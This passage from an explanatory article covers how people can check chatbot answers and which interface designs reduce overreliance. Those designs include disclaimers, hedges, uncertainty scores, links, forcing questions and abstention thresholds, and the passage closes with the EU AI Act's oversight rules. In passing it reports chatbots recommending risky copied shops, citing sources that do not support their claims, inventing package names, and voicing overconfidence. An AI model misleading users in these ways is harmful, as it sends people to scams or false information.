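| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% included it without comment, and 9% warned the shopper against it. If those shares were the same for each chatbot, about one in 12 Perplexity answers recommended a risky site. Small brands and questions about regional websites had more problems, so the rates would probably be lower for well-known brands.

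Opening a link from an AI answer is a poor way to check that a shop is genuine, because a copied shop also loads normally and shows the right logo. The shopper has to reach the real site some other way. Similarly, a software package whose name the AI invented will install if an attacker has registered that name.

For voting, shopping and many other everyday questions, a short routine is enough:

1. **Find the responsible body's own page.** For a voting deadline, that is the state or local election office. For a shop, it is the brand. Use an address from an official letter, the packaging or an old receipt instead of the link in the answer. To find a brand's site for another country, start from its main site. This step would catch many of the errors in the *Post*'s test, which usually came from other AI-generated websites.
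2. **Locate the passage.** Find the sentence that answers the question, then read what surrounds it for exceptions. An audit of 1,826 Perplexity citations about technology companies found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the figures cited, according to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026). The blog exists to document AI's failings, so the figure is better treated as a warning than as a typical rate.
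3. **Check its date.** Make sure the page covers this election, tax year or version of the rule. Outdated information was the recurring problem in Full Fact's test of chatbots, and an old official page can repeat it.

Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that their polling place is the library on Elm Street. The voter types in the county's web address from their registration card, enters their home address on the site, and sees that the polling place for this November is the high school. The library was the polling place two years ago. The check takes about three minutes, while a voter who goes to the wrong building on election day could lose an hour or miss the chance to vote.

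None of the tests measured how many errors this routine would catch. It is likely to work well when one body sets the answer, as with a deadline or an official shop address. It works less well when the voter has to interpret a rule, such as whether someone who moved last month can still vote at their old address. In that case, the official page should also have a phone number, and the person who answers can ask about details the voter did not know mattered.

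## Can the design of an AI system make people check more?

The routines for lawyers, doctors and voters work only if people remember to use them. Developers can also build warnings, hedges, links or obstacles into a chatbot, and researchers have tested many of these designs.

A good design makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones. A warning that only makes people more sceptical in general does not meet this standard.

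### Disclaimers

OpenAI displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar warning in a preregistered experiment with 508 adults in Germany. Participants read a chatbot conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen, some after reading a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

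The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their existing attitudes towards chatbots mattered far more. Many people may not have taken in the warning, since 55% of participants failed the attention check, but the results were similar when those participants were excluded.

The experiment cannot show whether the warning would help people reject errors, because the conversation contained only correct information, which a good disclaimer should not make people doubt.

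Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer with both right and wrong advice. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, and each of the other three saw one change to it:

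- **A disclaimer** after every answer reminded people to verify it, because the model might not know their full situation.
- **Highlighting** marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- **A withheld answer** gave the argument or calculation but left people to work out the conclusion.

The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions after initially disagreeing with it. The rates for wrong advice and the differences are calculated from the published figures.

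| Design | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the disclaimer met the standard, and it was the only design that significantly improved the ratio of the two rates. However, each person answered just two logic questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve that ratio on the jar estimates. It may also work less well in a product that people use every day. Bo and colleagues caution that users can learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

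The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. One measured trust after people received general information about a chatbot, while the other measured what people did after being told to verify each answer. People can follow an instruction to check without changing their opinion of the chatbot.

### Expressed uncertainty

A hedge can show which answers are doubtful, unlike a disclaimer that is the same for every answer. In an experiment from September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw unhedged answers got 64% of the questions right, while those whose system began some answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", got 73%. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance.

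The first-person hedges met the standard, helping people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones, although that comparison was exploratory. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People with no AI still did slightly better, at 74%.

Developers can also show uncertainty as a number or a colour. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three such displays in a trial with 192 people. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared model answers, half of which were wrong. They could open the model's links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

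| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| One score per reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays made people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting made them agree with the model more often overall. People checked less when they saw the step-by-step scores, opening links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detailed display made people feel able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

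Another problem with highlighting is that it measures how predictable a word was rather than whether a claim is true. A model may give "roughly" a low probability only because "about" would have fitted equally well, so the word would appear in red even if the figure after it is correct. A common misconception may contain no unlikely words, in which case none of it would be highlighted.

A hedge or score helps only if the model is calibrated, so that the answers it marks as doubtful really are wrong more often. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, hedges 20 of the 100, and its user rejects every hedged answer:

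| Where the hedges fall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 points |
| On 12 wrong and 8 right answers | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 50 points |

A model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. Models assigned almost no confidence to some wrong answers when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when they had given the same answers themselves.

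Calibration can improve, however. When the model in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) stated at least 70% confidence, it was right only 24% of the time before calibration and 78% of the time afterward. The weak results for uncertainty displays may therefore be due more to poor scores than to the idea of showing them. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used scores of the quality that current models produce, and Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggests that people would benefit from better ones.

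### Sources, explanations and contradictions

People can use links to check an answer, but an explanation adds more claims for them to believe. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that separated the effects of the two. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw prepared answers attributed to a fictitious model. Half of these answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

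| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first difference is negative because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Links alone met the standard, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing. When people got links and explanations together, as they often do from chatbots with web search, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they got neither.

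Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that offered them. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Even those who opened a link usually kept the wrong answer, and they may have been more careful people anyway.

The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so the benefit may not carry over to a system that cites poor sources. Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust when people did not look at them.

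Checking also has to be easy enough to be worth doing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. A link that opens at the sentence supporting a claim should therefore help more than one that opens a 40-page report, although Kim and colleagues did not compare the two.

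Contradictions helped people reject some wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory, and people accepted those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half.

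Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, which would probably help with this kind of error. But their experiment tested only contradictions that people noticed for themselves. It also included no correct answers that contained contradictions, and highlighting a harmless slip in such an answer could make someone reject its conclusion.

### Making people think before they accept

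Designers can also make an answer slightly harder to accept. One way, called *cognitive forcing*, is to make people think about a question before they can follow the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions of this with an AI that gave advice about food. Depending on the version, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the most effective ones.

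Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Such people also accepted more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

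The paper's abstract says the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most. People who answered them accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but they differed significantly only from the "what if" group, not from people who had no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate judgements than no questions. These results are weak evidence that either kind of question helps. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group accepted the most faulty drafts.

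Extra effort can also make people use good advice less. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, people with ordinary advice moved their estimate at least slightly towards good advice 91% of the time and towards bad advice 85% of the time. When they had to do the final sum themselves, those rates fell to 67% and 57%. People mostly became less willing to use any advice, and the time they spent on it, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, nearly doubled. They also rated all three of the study's designs as less helpful than ordinary advice.

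Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people try six obstacles to using a chatbot during short writing tasks. One made them draft their own response before seeing the chatbot's, and another blurred the reply unless they held down four keys at once. All six increased workload and time taken, but they also made people feel more ownership of the result. The obstacles could help when they kept people working on the content, but they got in the way when people had to focus on the interface. The study did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

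A clarifying question also adds a step before the answer, but it can make people check less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three responses broke one of the stated requirements, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot this by comparing the response with the requirements on the same screen.

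| Condition | Correct responses accepted unchanged | Faulty responses accepted unchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 24 points |

Some of the increase for correct responses was appropriate, because those responses now matched people's preferences. But people also spent less time reading, 55 seconds on average instead of 81, and accepted more errors. They accepted 60% of errors in parts of the plan that the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% of errors elsewhere. Answering a question about installation may have made people feel that the chatbot had dealt with it. People were also more satisfied, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would see an improvement and miss the increase in accepted errors.

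### Declining to answer

An AI system can keep users from accepting some wrong answers by declining to answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers can use estimates of uncertainty to decide when a system should abstain or ask for clarification. But a model that declines more often also withholds some right answers.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model receives 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answer to 60 of them, 75% sure on 20, and 30% sure on the other 20. The developer can choose how sure it must be before it answers:

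| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 78 | 22 | 0 | 22% |
| At least 75% sure | 72 | 8 | 20 | 10% |
| At least 95% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 5% |

Declining the most doubtful questions avoids 14 wrong answers but loses six right ones, which is worthwhile for most purposes. Declining the next most doubtful questions avoids five wrong answers but loses 15 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good, which might be true for a drug dose but probably not for a film recommendation. A developer could therefore set different thresholds for different subjects, or let users choose.

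Companies have a commercial reason to set the threshold for answering low. Customers notice when a chatbot declines to answer, but they may never discover that an answer was wrong. A company whose model declines more often can therefore look worse than a competitor whose model makes more errors. The experiments offer some indirect support for this, since first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. Companies may still choose a higher threshold, because some customers, such as law firms or hospitals, may prefer a model that declines. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, leaves many more hard questions unanswered than GPT-6 Astra does.

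### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

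The article gives providers considerable freedom in how they achieve this. A provider that only adds a warning would have little evidence that it works, because the results for disclaimers are mixed. The Act is more specific about certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should therefore take their deadline from the current consolidated text of the law instead of an older summary.

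Article 14 does not cover ordinary chatbot answers, such as a reply to a traveller's question about passport rules. However, a company that builds a language model into a tool for ranking job applicants will normally have to meet the article's requirements.
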